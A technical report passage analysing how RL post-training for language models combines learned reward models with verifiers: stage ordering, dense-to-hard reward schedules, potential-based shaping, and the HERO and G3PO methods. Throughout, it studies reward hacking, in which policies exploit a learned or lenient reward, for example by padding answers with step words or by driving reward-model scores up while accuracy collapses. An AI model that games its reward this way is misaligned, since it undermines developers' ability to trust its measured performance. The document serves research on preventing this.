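The argument for training only briefly on a learned reward is sound but limited. In the 2022 overoptimization experiment, true quality rose before it fell, so a short run can capture much of the improvement with little of the later decline. For every task without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps.

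In R1, the preference rewards stayed on once they had started, so starting them late kept them brief. DeepSeek could also have kept them brief by using them in the first 400 steps and running 1,300 verified steps afterwards, so R1 doesn't show that the learned reward has to come last. DeepSeek published no comparison with 200 or 800 steps, with the reverse order, or with the general prompts spread thinly over the whole stage. The best length could be much longer than 400 steps or slightly shorter.

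The learned reward's position does change what training follows it. Later verified training might repair skills that the learned reward had damaged, but it might also reduce the preference gains.

Both effects also appear in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), where the chip company NVIDIA reversed the order, though the learned reward damaged instruction following rather than reasoning. NVIDIA trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on a learned reward for about 800 steps, then on verified instruction following, maths and code, and finally on software repair. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the learned reward cut the IFEval score from 66.3 to 45.5, and the verified stage that followed raised it to 83.3. The model's ArenaHard score rose from 71.7 to 89.9 on the learned reward and fell to 85.8 over the later stages, so it kept about three quarters of its preference gain.

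The LiveCodeBench coding score rose from 56.7 to 67.3 during the learned-reward stage, even though NVIDIA had removed maths and competitive programming prompts from that stage. NVIDIA attributes the gain to the reward model, which discouraged rambling and repetition so that more solutions finished within the length limit. An early NVIDIA study had trained on maths and code first. The company switched the order because models already trained on the learned reward started out better at maths and needed fewer steps of maths training.

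### What later laboratories did

Several laboratories ordered their training stages as DeepSeek did. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed the R1 recipe. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral trained first on maths, code and visual reasoning, then on general prompts, where an AI judge scored each answer by the share of rubric items it met. Scores on science and maths benchmarks held steady or improved in the second stage.

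Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) give the fullest explanation for this ordering in *Rufus-Air*. They put the learned preference reward last of eight stages to shorten the time spent optimizing a gameable reward. This reason is weaker for Rufus-Air than for R1, because the length of each Rufus-Air stage does not depend on its position. They also acknowledge that the order does not protect earlier gains, since every stage updates the same weights. The stage was brief, since they released the checkpoint from iteration 29. Its win rate on creative writing had risen from 38.6 to 53.0 percent, and the maths and instruction-following scores they monitored had changed by at most 1.3 points.

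Later models were trained on both signals at once. The Korean company Naver found that preference training after verified training slightly weakened reasoning, so it ran the two concurrently (*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report*, 2025). DeepSeek also merged reasoning, tool use and preference training into one stage, to avoid forgetting (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). That stage ran for thousands of steps, so DeepSeek had apparently stopped limiting the learned reward to the last 400. It also replaced the scalar reward model, at least for general tasks, with a language model that graded answers against a rubric for each prompt. The new advantage formula subtracts the group's mean reward but no longer divides by the spread, so the scale of the grader's scores now affects how far they move the policy, and thus the balance between the two signals.

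*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the mixed stage. It trains a specialist model for each domain with that domain's rewards, then trains a single model to imitate more than ten of these specialists. The single model writes its own answers and shifts its word-by-word probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. For tasks without a verifier, the policy also grades answers against rubrics, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to improve this grading too. Training specialists separately mostly removes the need to decide which reward comes first, but a specialist can still learn to exploit its judge, and the single model can learn the same behaviour by imitating it.

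Within a year, NVIDIA put the learned reward first, in the middle, last and alongside the verifier. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) put it in the middle, after instruction following and before code, for about 30 steps. The reason was that instruction training lowered preference scores, while the new reward model, which reasons before scoring, barely affected instruction following. The report concludes that the best order "is not a universal constant". *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) used the learned reward in a separate last stage of reinforcement learning, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combined both signals in one stage, sending each answer to its own verifier or reward model.

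*Nemotron-Cascade 2* also compares training lengths, which is rare. On hard ArenaHard prompts, 100 steps of preference training raised the score from 71.5 to 81.7, and 60 more steps lowered it to 80.7. Creative writing kept improving over those 60 steps, from 68.6 to 71.2, so the best stopping point depended on the task even within one run. Step counts also don't transfer well between laboratories, because the number of prompts per step differs. At 128 prompts per step, NVIDIA's 800 steps covered about 102,000 prompts and its 30 steps about 3,800, while R1's 400 steps covered at most 12,800.

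The choice of prompts may matter as much as the number of steps. Chang and colleagues found that an unfiltered set of dialogue prompts noticeably damaged coding and instruction following, and that a more varied set, which was hard for their reward model to score, damaged scientific reasoning. In NVIDIA's early experiments, leaving maths prompts in the preference stage lowered AIME 2025 results by 2 percent. DeepSeek's general prompts ranged from role-play to factual questions, and some may have been just as hard for its helpfulness model to score. If so, better filtering might have allowed a longer run without the drop in Codeforces results.

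## Moving from a dense reward to a hard one during training

DeepSeek used R1's learned preference reward only at the end of training. The opposite order starts with a dense reward, which gives almost every answer a distinct score, and moves to a hard reward, which credits only right answers. A weak policy then gets useful feedback before it can pass the verifier, but it may spend those early steps learning to exploit flaws in the dense reward.

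### Why easy feedback might come first

Curriculum learning means training on easier versions of a task before the full one. A curriculum can also apply to the reward, so that the problems stay the same while the standard for earning a reward rises. Verma recommends giving this kind of partial credit, for example to a list with some of the right items or a box that overlaps the right region, so that a group of wrong answers still produces an update.

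In *DocPO* (2026), the reward is a partial-credit score $M$ raised to a power $\gamma$ that grows during training. Suppose three answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. With $\gamma = 1$, their GRPO advantages are +0.89, +0.51 and −1.40. With $\gamma = 8$, they are +1.30, −0.18 and −1.13, so training reinforces the near miss at 0.8 early in the run but penalizes it later.

Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, worked out how much an easy start can save. In their simplest case, an agent has to choose a number close to a target. The dense reward falls steadily with distance from the target, while the sparse reward is a narrow bump around it. The time to learn is roughly

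$$t_{\text{dense}} \propto \log\frac{D}{\epsilon}, \qquad t_{\text{sparse}} \propto \frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}$$

where $D$ is the starting distance, $\epsilon$ is the error the agent may end with, and $d$ is the starting distance measured in widths of the bump. The second formula holds when $d$ is well above one. Doubling the distance barely matters with the dense reward. With the sparse one, going from three widths to six multiplies the learning time by roughly a hundred thousand. The effective width of the bump combines the tolerance of the reward with the randomness of the agent's own choices, so a more forgiving reward and more exploration help in the same way.

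In this model, curricula mattered most when the reward was sparse and effort was penalized, because an agent that seldom reached the target could learn to do nothing. Starting with easier training steered it away from that. Curricula made little difference when the reward was dense.

The argument only partly carries over to a learned reward. Widening the sparse bump doesn't move its peak, so an agent that climbs the wide version heads for the right target. A reward model's highest scores can be away from that target, and then the easy stage creates the bad solution instead of steering the policy past it. Verma reports a graded reward that held at 0.50 while accuracy fell.

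### The linear schedule in the two-answer case

The simplest schedule changes the weights along a straight line. If $w(t)$ is the weight on the hard reward at step $t$, and the change runs from step $T_s$ to step $T_e$, then

$$R(t) = w(t)\,R_{\text{hard}} + \big(1 - w(t)\big)\,R_{\text{dense}}, \qquad w(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_s \\[2pt] \dfrac{t - T_s}{T_e - T_s} & T_s \le t < T_e \\[4pt] 1 & t \ge T_e \end{cases}$$

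In the earlier toy case with one honest and one exploiting answer, a ramp from step 50 to step 150 changes their combined rewards as follows.

| Step | Hard weight | Honest answer | Exploiting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 79 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The exploiting answer gets a higher reward until the hard weight passes 2/7, just before step 79. More generally, if an exploit's dense score is higher than the honest answer's by $\delta$, the honest answer gets the higher reward once the weight exceeds $\delta/(1+\delta)$. An exploit with an edge of only 0.1 loses its advantage around step 59. The weight reaches 0.5 at step 100, and above that value every correct answer outranks every incorrect one.

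Under GRPO, only the ranking of the two answers matters, so the gradual ramp acts like a sudden switch between steps 78 and 79.

### Unlearning what the dense reward taught

How much harm have those 78 steps done? In the toy case, at a constant learning rate, each GRPO step after the crossover undoes one step before it on average, so the policy returns to its original rate of exploitation at about step 157. If the updates follow the raw reward gap instead, the large gaps late in the ramp bring it back by about step 139. In a run of 200 steps, most of the training goes on learning the exploit and unlearning it again. (The toy case leaves out the benefit of the dense stage, since the policy already knows the honest answer.)

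These averages assume that the policy still produces some honest answers, since a GRPO group without any gives no update under the hard reward. In groups of eight, the size used in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a policy that exploits 99 percent of the time gets no update on 92 percent of prompts. At 99.9 percent, it gets no update on over 99 percent of prompts, which is the same all-fail problem that the dense stage was supposed to solve.

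A KL penalty during the dense stage could help. With the penalty weight of 0.1 used in the earlier calculation, exploitation settles at about 36 percent, and nearly every group of eight still contains an honest answer.

Even when honest answers are common, training on the hard reward can correct only habits that lead the policy to wrong final answers. Suppose the dense reward teaches the policy to pad its solutions with unnecessary steps, and the padding changes no final answers. The hard reward is the same with or without the padding, so nothing in the later stage removes it.

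Verified training can at least sometimes reverse damage that the verifier can detect. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade, the learned reward damaged instruction following, and verified training then raised it above its original level. The model still followed many instructions when the verified stage began, so it had successes to learn from.

### Sahoo's test on school maths

Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, compared both orders with using only a hard reward or only a dense reward. The policy was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and the task was GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems. Sahoo trained small added matrices (LoRA adapters) instead of all the model's weights, running GRPO for 200 steps on 1,000 problems and sampling four answers to one problem at each step. The hard reward was 1 for an exact match plus a small bonus for the right format,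 with the total capped at 1. The mixed runs used the linear schedule above, from step 50 to step 150. Sahoo ran each reward once, with the same random seed, and tested the final models on 100 held-out problems.

| Training reward | Test accuracy | Average training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 40% | 0.287 |
| Dense only | 28% | 0.589 |
| Dense, then hard | 33% | 0.588 |
| Hard, then dense | 33% | 0.589 |

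One hundred problems are too few to show that a direct accuracy signal is hard to beat on precise tasks such as arithmetic, as Sahoo concludes, though it may be true. The 7-point gap between 40 and 33 percent has a standard error of 6.8 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from −6 to +20. Even the 12-point gap between the hard and dense rewards is only 1.8 standard errors.

All four models answered the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem could be more sensitive. The 7-point gap would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold only if there were nine or fewer problems that one of the two models solved and the other missed, which is unlikely for models with so many wrong answers. Reliably detecting a true gap of that size would take about 740 test problems per model, and several seeds, since a second run with the same reward could easily end a few points higher or lower.

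It is also unclear which reward the mixed runs trained on. The configuration printed with the paper puts the ramp between steps 3 and 7, with two answers per problem. If those were the real settings, the dense-then-hard run used the hard reward for all but its first few steps, and its 7-point deficit against the hard-only run is mostly noise. But both mixed runs averaged almost exactly the same reward as the dense-only run, whereas an even mix of the two signals would probably have averaged about 0.44. The dense reward may therefore have dominated both runs despite the schedule. Either way, the two scores of 33 percent are poor evidence that the order makes no difference.

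The dense reward was not a learned one either. Sahoo wrote it by hand as a weighted sum of four parts:

- closeness of the final number to the true answer (0.4)
- the model's confidence in its own text (0.25)
- signs of reasoning, such as length, step words and maths symbols (0.2)
- agreement between the reasoning and the answer (0.15)

The first part needs the true answer for every rollout, so the dense stage saved no verification. It also gave very little reward for being exactly right. Answering 90 when the truth is 100 earns 0.93 out of 1 for closeness under Sahoo's formula. After weighting, correcting the number adds less than 0.03 to that part of the reward, while step words such as "first" and "second" can add as much as 0.06. Sahoo acknowledges that a model can game such components. The experiment compares a strict answer key with a lenient, rather exploitable one. A reward model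 that never sees the answer could behave quite differently.

### Choosing a schedule by forking the run

A fixed ramp requires the developer to predict when the hard reward will become more useful. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng et al., 2026) tests this during training instead. It saves a checkpoint, copies the policy and its training state, and trains each copy briefly on a different candidate reward. It then measures every copy by the same real outcome, such as task success. This comparison is cleaner than one between separate runs from the start because the copies share the same history.

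Repeating the forks at several checkpoints shows whether the best reward changes as the policy improves. If one reward wins from the first reliable comparison onward, Wu and colleagues use it throughout. If an early winner later loses its lead for good, they use two stages. If the results are unclear, they fall back on a cautious rule with no switch. The method suits a short list of candidates because one round of tests with three rewards, four checkpoints and forks of 400 updates requires 4,800 extra updates.

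In the main task, FrankaCabinet, a simulated robot arm opens a cabinet. Success is rare at first. The candidate rewards included a dense one for early progress and one closer to the real task. Each figure below is an average over eight seeds.

| Training schedule | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task reward throughout, with extra training equal to the cost of the forks | 0.339 | 0.019 |
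| Dense reward, switching at epoch 50 | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward, switching at epoch 100 | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The short warm-up did best on both measures, but the peak result is uncertain. A paired test of the warm-up against the task reward alone gave $p = 0.305$, and the extra training closed most of the gap in peak success. The extra training did not improve final success, so final success is the better argument for the warm-up. On four seeds, training directly on the task reward never got above 0.03, while the warm-up reached between 0.18 and 0.66. On the three seeds where direct training had done best, the warm-up did worse. Some of this pattern is chance, since unusually bad or good runs tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, but the curriculum argument also predicts it.

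In another set of results in the paper, also over eight seeds, a hard switch at epoch 50 reaches a peak of only 0.185 and a final success of 0.120. That peak is below direct training, so the peak gain may not be real.

Wu and colleagues seem to have chosen the winning switch time, 50, by comparing schedules on three seeds. They then tested it on the other five, where it reached a peak of 0.394. The choice probably didn't come from the forks, since the earliest ones started from checkpoint 500 and none from that point gave a reliable winner. The results also depended on fork length. From checkpoint 1500, one reward won in every repeat with forks of 100 updates, and another won in every repeat with forks of 400. The reward that helps soonest, which short forks identify, may therefore not be the one that helps most.

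A warm-up often made no difference, or none that Wu and colleagues could rely on:

- In BallBalance, the task reward was already dense, and every schedule reached the maximum score.
- In CartPole and Ant, two standard control tasks, the benefit was unreliable.
- In FrankaCubeStack, which involves stacking cubes, every schedule failed, so there was no success to compare.

Results also varied when a language model wrote the candidate rewards for FrankaCabinet. The warm-up raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639 with one set of candidates, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 with another. For the second set, the three seeds used to choose a schedule gave better results without a warm-up. Automatic rules for picking the reward during training did worse than never switching, with peak success between 0.05 and 0.11.

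Forking is appealing when verification for a language model is scarce, because the developer can use verified answers to compare the copies instead of verifying every rollout. But the difference between the copies' scores must exceed the noise in the test. With 100 test problems per copy, that requires a gap of about 13 or 14 points at the accuracy levels in Sahoo's experiment.

### Dense rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

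Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) favour the opposite order in *From Sparse to Dense*. In robot-arm and 3D maze tasks, they compared sparse rewards, dense rewards and switching between the two in either order. Training went best when they switched from sparse to dense. They suggest that exploring freely helps the agent learn about its surroundings in general before stronger guidance begins. Their agents kept moving and seeing new places even without a reward. When all of a language model's answers fail, it learns nothing comparable from GRPO, so this result may not carry over to problems the model can't yet solve.

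Their dense reward also had a special form, which ensures that it can't make a bad policy the best one. The theory comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Let $\Phi(s)$, the potential, be any score for how promising a state $s$ is. When an action takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$, the extra reward is

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

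where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F$ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some tasks, unless one assumes more about the task.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem, describes a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because researchers had rewarded it for riding towards a goal but had not penalized it for riding away. With a potential, riding away subtracts the bonus that riding towards the goal added, so (without discounting) a full circle earns no net bonus.

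The same cancellation happens over a whole episode of $N$ steps, where all the intermediate potentials drop out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does, but the final one depends on where it ends up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the potential must therefore be zero wherever an episode stops. In the paper's example, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Unless $\gamma$ is very small, the agent prefers the ending with no reward.

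A learned score on a finished answer breaks this condition. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the episode ends when the answer is complete. Adding the reward model's score then is equivalent to giving the final state a potential equal to the score, which differs between answers. Setting the final potential to zero restores the guarantee, but the bonuses then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every answer to the prompt. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so this constant cancels. A potential-based bonus therefore can't help rank finished answers.

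It can still help assign credit within an answer. In the toy case without discounting, an honest solution might earn 0.6 as it takes shape, then lose 0.6 and gain 1 from the verifier at the end, for a total of 1. The exploiting solution would earn 1 along the way, then lose it at the end and fail the verifier, for a total of 0. *TACO* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent that uses tools, rewarding the change in a trial answer's correctness from before a tool call to after it. It does not claim the full guarantee, because it applies the bonus to whole trajectories under GRPO normalization and the trial answer only approximates the value of the state.

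*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) gives wrong answers a reward of 0 and correct ones a reward between 0.8 and 1, depending on a learned score for the quality of their reasoning. The paper claims that this preserves the optimal policies, but its proof doesn't meet the final-state condition because it leaves the learned score in place at the end of the answer. Two correct answers that the verifier scores equally might earn 0.84 and 0.98, so only one of them remains optimal.

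A weaker guarantee does hold. If the policy can always answer correctly, doing so is still its best strategy under the new reward. If it can't, the learned score may lower accuracy, because being right 85 percent of the time with a reward of 0.98 yields a higher average reward than being right 95 percent of the time with a reward of 0.84. In the experiments, however, the extra score raised average accuracy, for example from 44.0 to 46.0 percent on maths for a 7-billion-parameter model.

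Potentials may also change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential throughout a run without losing the guarantee. For extra rewards that aren't potential-based, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES, a method that shrinks them until only the original reward remains.

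The linear ramp has the same effect on a learned score. From step 150 in the example, only the verifier determines which policy is best. If a policy still almost never produces an honest answer by then, it may not learn to do so in the remaining 50 steps.

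## HERO: a verifier sorts the answers and a reward model ranks them

HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) uses both the verifier and the reward model at every step, whereas a schedule changes their weights during a run. The verifier splits each group of answers into accepted and rejected, and the reward model ranks the answers within each part. Tao and colleagues at Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison designed HERO after measuring how often each kind of grader is wrong.

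### Measuring the graders

The HERO paper uses 750 answers from three language models to the 250 problems in HardVerify-Math, a benchmark of maths problems that are difficult or have answers in awkward formats. Recall is the share of correct answers that a grader accepts, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, gives scores instead of verdicts, so the paper counts any answer that scores above a chosen threshold as accepted.

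| Grader | Recall | Precision | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict matching rule | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% |
| Improved Math-Verify rule | 68.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Small language model trained as a verifier | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 76.6% | 23.9% |
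| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% |

The rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones. The Math-Verify library, for example, rejected two correct lists of numbers that were in the opposite order from the reference.

Raising the reward model's threshold doesn't make it a good verifier. At a threshold of 7, it accepts fewer correct answers than the best rule does and still accepts 18 percent of the wrong ones. That share would probably be higher during training, because none of the three models had learned to exploit this reward model.

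The reward model can still help with the answers that a rule rejects, because some of them are correct. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about 52 percent of the 750 answers were correct, including about a quarter of those that the best rule rejected and about 40 percent of those that the library rejected.

### Stratified normalization

HERO first samples a group of answers and runs the verifier on each. It then rescales the reward model's scores separately among the accepted and the rejected answers, so that the lowest score in each part becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Finally, it squeezes the rescaled scores into a narrow band around the verifier's verdict:

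$$s = \frac{m - m_{\text{low}}}{m_{\text{high}} - m_{\text{low}} + \epsilon}, \qquad \hat r = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(2s - 1) & \text{if the verifier rejects} \\[4pt] 1 + \beta\,(2s - 1) & \text{if the verifier accepts} \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the answer's learned score, $m_{\text{low}}$ and $m_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest scores in its own part, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Tao and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.05 when the training problems were easy to verify and to 0.1 otherwise. At 0.05, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The formula allows $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be as high as 1, but the two reward ranges stay separate only while $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1.

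The table shows the rewards at 0.05 for two invented groups of four.

| Group | Verdict | Learned score | HERO reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | pass | 6 | 1.05 |
| Mixed | pass | 2 | 0.95 |
| Mixed | fail | 8 | 0.05 |
| Mixed | fail | 3 | −0.05 |
| All-fail | fail | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| All-fail | fail | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| All-fail | fail | 0.3 | −0.025 |
| All-fail | fail | 0.2 | −0.05 |

In the mixed group, a wrong answer has the highest learned score but gets a far lower reward than either correct answer. In the all-fail group, where the verifier alone would give no update, the rewards differ.

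HERO then multiplies all the rewards in a group by a weight that depends on how much the learned scores vary:

$$w(\sigma_u) = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma_u - \bar\sigma)}}$$

Here $\sigma_u$ is the spread of the reward model's scores for the prompt, $\bar\sigma$ is a running average of that spread, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight changes. The main text gives a minimum weight of 0.5, a maximum of 2 and a $k$ of 5, while the appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6. With the main text's values, a prompt with average spread gets a weight of 1.25. HERO gives more weight to prompts with widely varying scores on the theory that the policy can learn more from them, but the variation could also mean that the reward model is erratic on those prompts.

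### Training and results

Tao and colleagues built their training sets by generating solutions to 40,000 maths problems and running a rule-based verifier on them. The easy-to-verify set contains 2,000 problems whose solutions passed, and the hard-to-verify set contains 2,000 whose solutions failed. A third set mixes 1,000 problems of each kind. A solution can fail because it is wrong, not just because it is hard to verify, so the hard-to-verify set probably includes problems that are just hard to solve.

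The HERO experiments briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on its own correct solutions, then trained it with GRPO, sampling eight answers per prompt. The evaluation used four benchmarks with easily checked answers and two with answers that are harder to check. For those two, GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
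|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO came first in every row, but its lead was largest after training on problems that the verifier could check. After training on the hard-to-verify set, it beat the reward model alone by only 1.7 and 2.8 points. Training on that set with the verifier alone slightly lowered the model's score on the easy tests, which was 48.2 before reinforcement learning.

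The reward-model-only scores on all four easy benchmarks are identical for the hard-to-verify and mixed training sets. Two different runs are very unlikely to match this exactly, so one set of scores was probably copied by mistake.

HERO also had the best averages on a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, where it led by 2.3 to 3.7 points on the hard-to-verify tests.

A better verifier can achieve part of HERO's gain. With a 7-billion-parameter language model as a pass-or-fail verifier, training on the easy-to-verify set produced a score of 62.5 on the hard-to-verify tests, more than halfway from the rule-based verifier's 57.1 to HERO's 66.3.

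### Ablations and plain blending

The ablations used the easy-to-verify training set, and their hard-to-verify scores come only from HardVerify-Math. On that benchmark, a version that ranked neither the accepted nor the rejected answers scored 62.2. Ranking only the accepted answers raised this to 65.2, ranking only the rejected ones raised it to 68.4, and ranking both raised it to 73.2. Ranking the rejected answers may help more because the reward model scores correct answers that the rule missed above other rejected ones, or because it provides a training signal when the rule rejects every answer. The ablation can't separate these explanations.

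Small differences on this benchmark mean little. With 250 problems and one answer to each, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4 points. HERO's 12-point lead over the verifier alone is too large to dismiss as sampling error, though the scores don't show how much a second training run would differ. The other ablations are less certain:

- Removing the prompt weights lowered the score from 73.2 to 69.4.
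- Widening the bands from 0.05 to 0.1 and 0.2 lowered it to 69.8 and 68.6. On the mixed training set, 0.1 did best.
- A reward model with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion gave 71.4.

A plain weighted sum of the two signals scored 60.2, 61.4 and 60.4 with verifier weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The verifier alone scored 61.0, so summing the two added essentially nothing. Tao and colleagues attribute this to learned scores that don't match correctness.

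The scale of the scores may also have mattered. A verifier weight above one half guarantees that correct answers outrank wrong ones only when learned scores lie between 0 and 1, and in one of their runs AceMath's average score rose from below 5 to above 40. If they added the raw scores, a wrong answer that scored more than 9 points higher than a correct one would outrank it even at a verifier weight of 0.9.

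### Does the narrow band limit exploitation?

In a group with both correct and wrong answers, a wrong answer can't rank above a correct one, however high its learned score, provided that the verifier judges both correctly. When the verifier rejects every answer, the reward model alone sets the order, and the band on its scores limits the size of the update only if the training algorithm preserves the size of the rewards.

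Standard GRPO divides by the group's spread, which cancels the effect of $\alpha$ when every answer fails or every answer passes. The all-fail group in the example gets advantages of +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26 whether $\alpha$ is 0.05 or 1, and the raw learned scores would give the same advantages.

The division should also cancel the prompt weights, since each weight multiplies every reward in its group by the same number. The runs with and without weights would then differ only by chance, which could explain a gap of 3.8 points on 250 problems. The paper calls the technique "advantage reweighting", so its code may instead apply the weights to the advantages, after the division. The weights would then have an effect, but this would not restore the narrow band in an all-fail group.

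Tao and colleagues trained HERO with the open-source framework verl. Users can turn off the division with a setting, according to verl's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*. The hyperparameters published for HERO don't include that setting, so the division was probably on.

How much this matters depends on how often the verifier rejects every answer in a group, which happens more with a strict verifier. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time and the verifier's misses are independent. The chance that the verifier rejects all eight answers in a group is then 3.5 percent with the best rule in the first table, 18 percent with the Math-Verify library and 66 percent with the strict rule. Real misses depend on the format of the reference answer, so they tend to affect a whole group at once, which makes rejected groups more common than they would be if misses were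 independent. The paper is inconsistent about whether HERO trained with the best rule or the library.

Tao and colleagues also trained policies with the reward model alone. On the hard-to-verify problems, the average score from the reward model passed 30 within 100 steps, but accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from about 75 percent at step 50 to below 20 percent at step 100 and effectively zero by step 150. On the mixed set, accuracy reached about 80 percent at step 100 and then collapsed as well. Training on the easy-to-verify set caused no collapse.

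HERO is most at risk of collapse on the hard-to-verify set, where, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, the verifier rejects every answer to many prompts. On those prompts, its update should match that of the run that collapsed. The Qwen runs also had no KL penalty to slow the policy's drift. HERO's published training curves are good evidence that training is stable when the verifier works. They come from the easy-to-verify set, where accuracy reached about 85 percent by step 120 and stayed near there until step 300.

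The final scores don't resolve the question either. The table lists a MATH500 score of 79.6 percent for training with the reward model on hard-to-verify problems, so that score must come from before the collapse or from another run. Comparing checkpoints near their peaks doesn't show what happens later in training.

Tao and colleagues measured how often the reward model scored an accepted answer above a rejected one in the same group. In the median group, it did so 92 percent of the time, but in about one group in seven its ranking was close to random. The comparison requires both kinds of answer, so it also doesn't measure the reward model's accuracy where it acts alone, in groups whose answers were all accepted or all rejected.

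Without the division, the narrow band would take effect. The largest advantage in the example's all-fail group would be 0.05, compared with 0.55 in the mixed group, and $\alpha$ would control the difference. Even then, an optimizer such as Adam rescales updates by their recent size, so a long stretch of mostly failed groups could still move the policy quickly.

### Ranking without a band

G3PO, the ranking method from the start of the report, computes advantages from the order of the answers alone. If $\rho_i$ is an answer's rank in a group of $G$, its advantage is

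$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G - 1}$$

and tied answers share their average rank. The table applies HERO and G3PO to the same mixed group. The last column normalizes the verdicts and the learned scores separately and then adds them.

| Verdict | Learned score | HERO | G3PO | Normalized separately, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | 6 | +1.09 | +2.00 | +1.52 |
| pass | 2 | +0.90 | +0.67 | −0.15 |
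| fail | 8 | −0.90 | −0.67 | +0.36 |
| fail | 3 | −1.09 | −2.00 | −1.73 |

Separate normalization puts a wrong answer above a correct one. In Pronesti and colleagues' maths experiments, this method averaged 37.6 percent, about the same as an unweighted sum and well below G3PO's 42.1 percent.

HERO and G3PO rank the answers in the same order, but the learned score has much more influence in G3PO. The two correct answers are 1.33 apart under G3PO and 0.20 apart under HERO.

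G3PO's even spacing also makes some wrong answers more likely when correct answers are rare. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets +2, but the three best-scoring wrong answers also get positive advantages of +1.43, +0.86 and +0.29. Under HERO, all seven wrong answers get negative advantages, because one correct answer lifts the average above the whole lower band. Ranking every correct answer above every wrong one is therefore not enough to keep a policy from learning wrong answers. G3PO's good maths results suggest that this did little harm with its reward model, but Pronesti and colleagues did not compare G3PO with HERO.

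When every answer fails, G3PO still spreads the advantages from +2 to −2. For a group of eight without ties, the mean squared advantage is 1.71, roughly twice that of GRPO, so the learned score affects training even more in these groups. G3PO's answers also grew longer over the tripled training run, from an average of 395 tokens to 740.

Outside maths, G3PO averaged 65.2 percent on medical multiple-choice questions, compared with 62.7 for the verifier alone. Training on the learned score alone produced medical answers that Pronesti and colleagues could not parse reliably. A verifier easily prevents this failure because unreadable answers don't pass.

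### Scoring steps and normalizing the signals separately

Separate normalization looks more promising when the learned signal judges individual steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from rubric rewards, for which a language model judges a solution against a list of criteria. Existing methods combine these judgements into one score for the whole solution, which rewards or penalizes every step alike. But in a sample of 1,000 solutions, 18.2 percent of the steps in solutions with correct final answers were wrong, and 49.9 percent of the steps in solutions with wrong final answers were correct.

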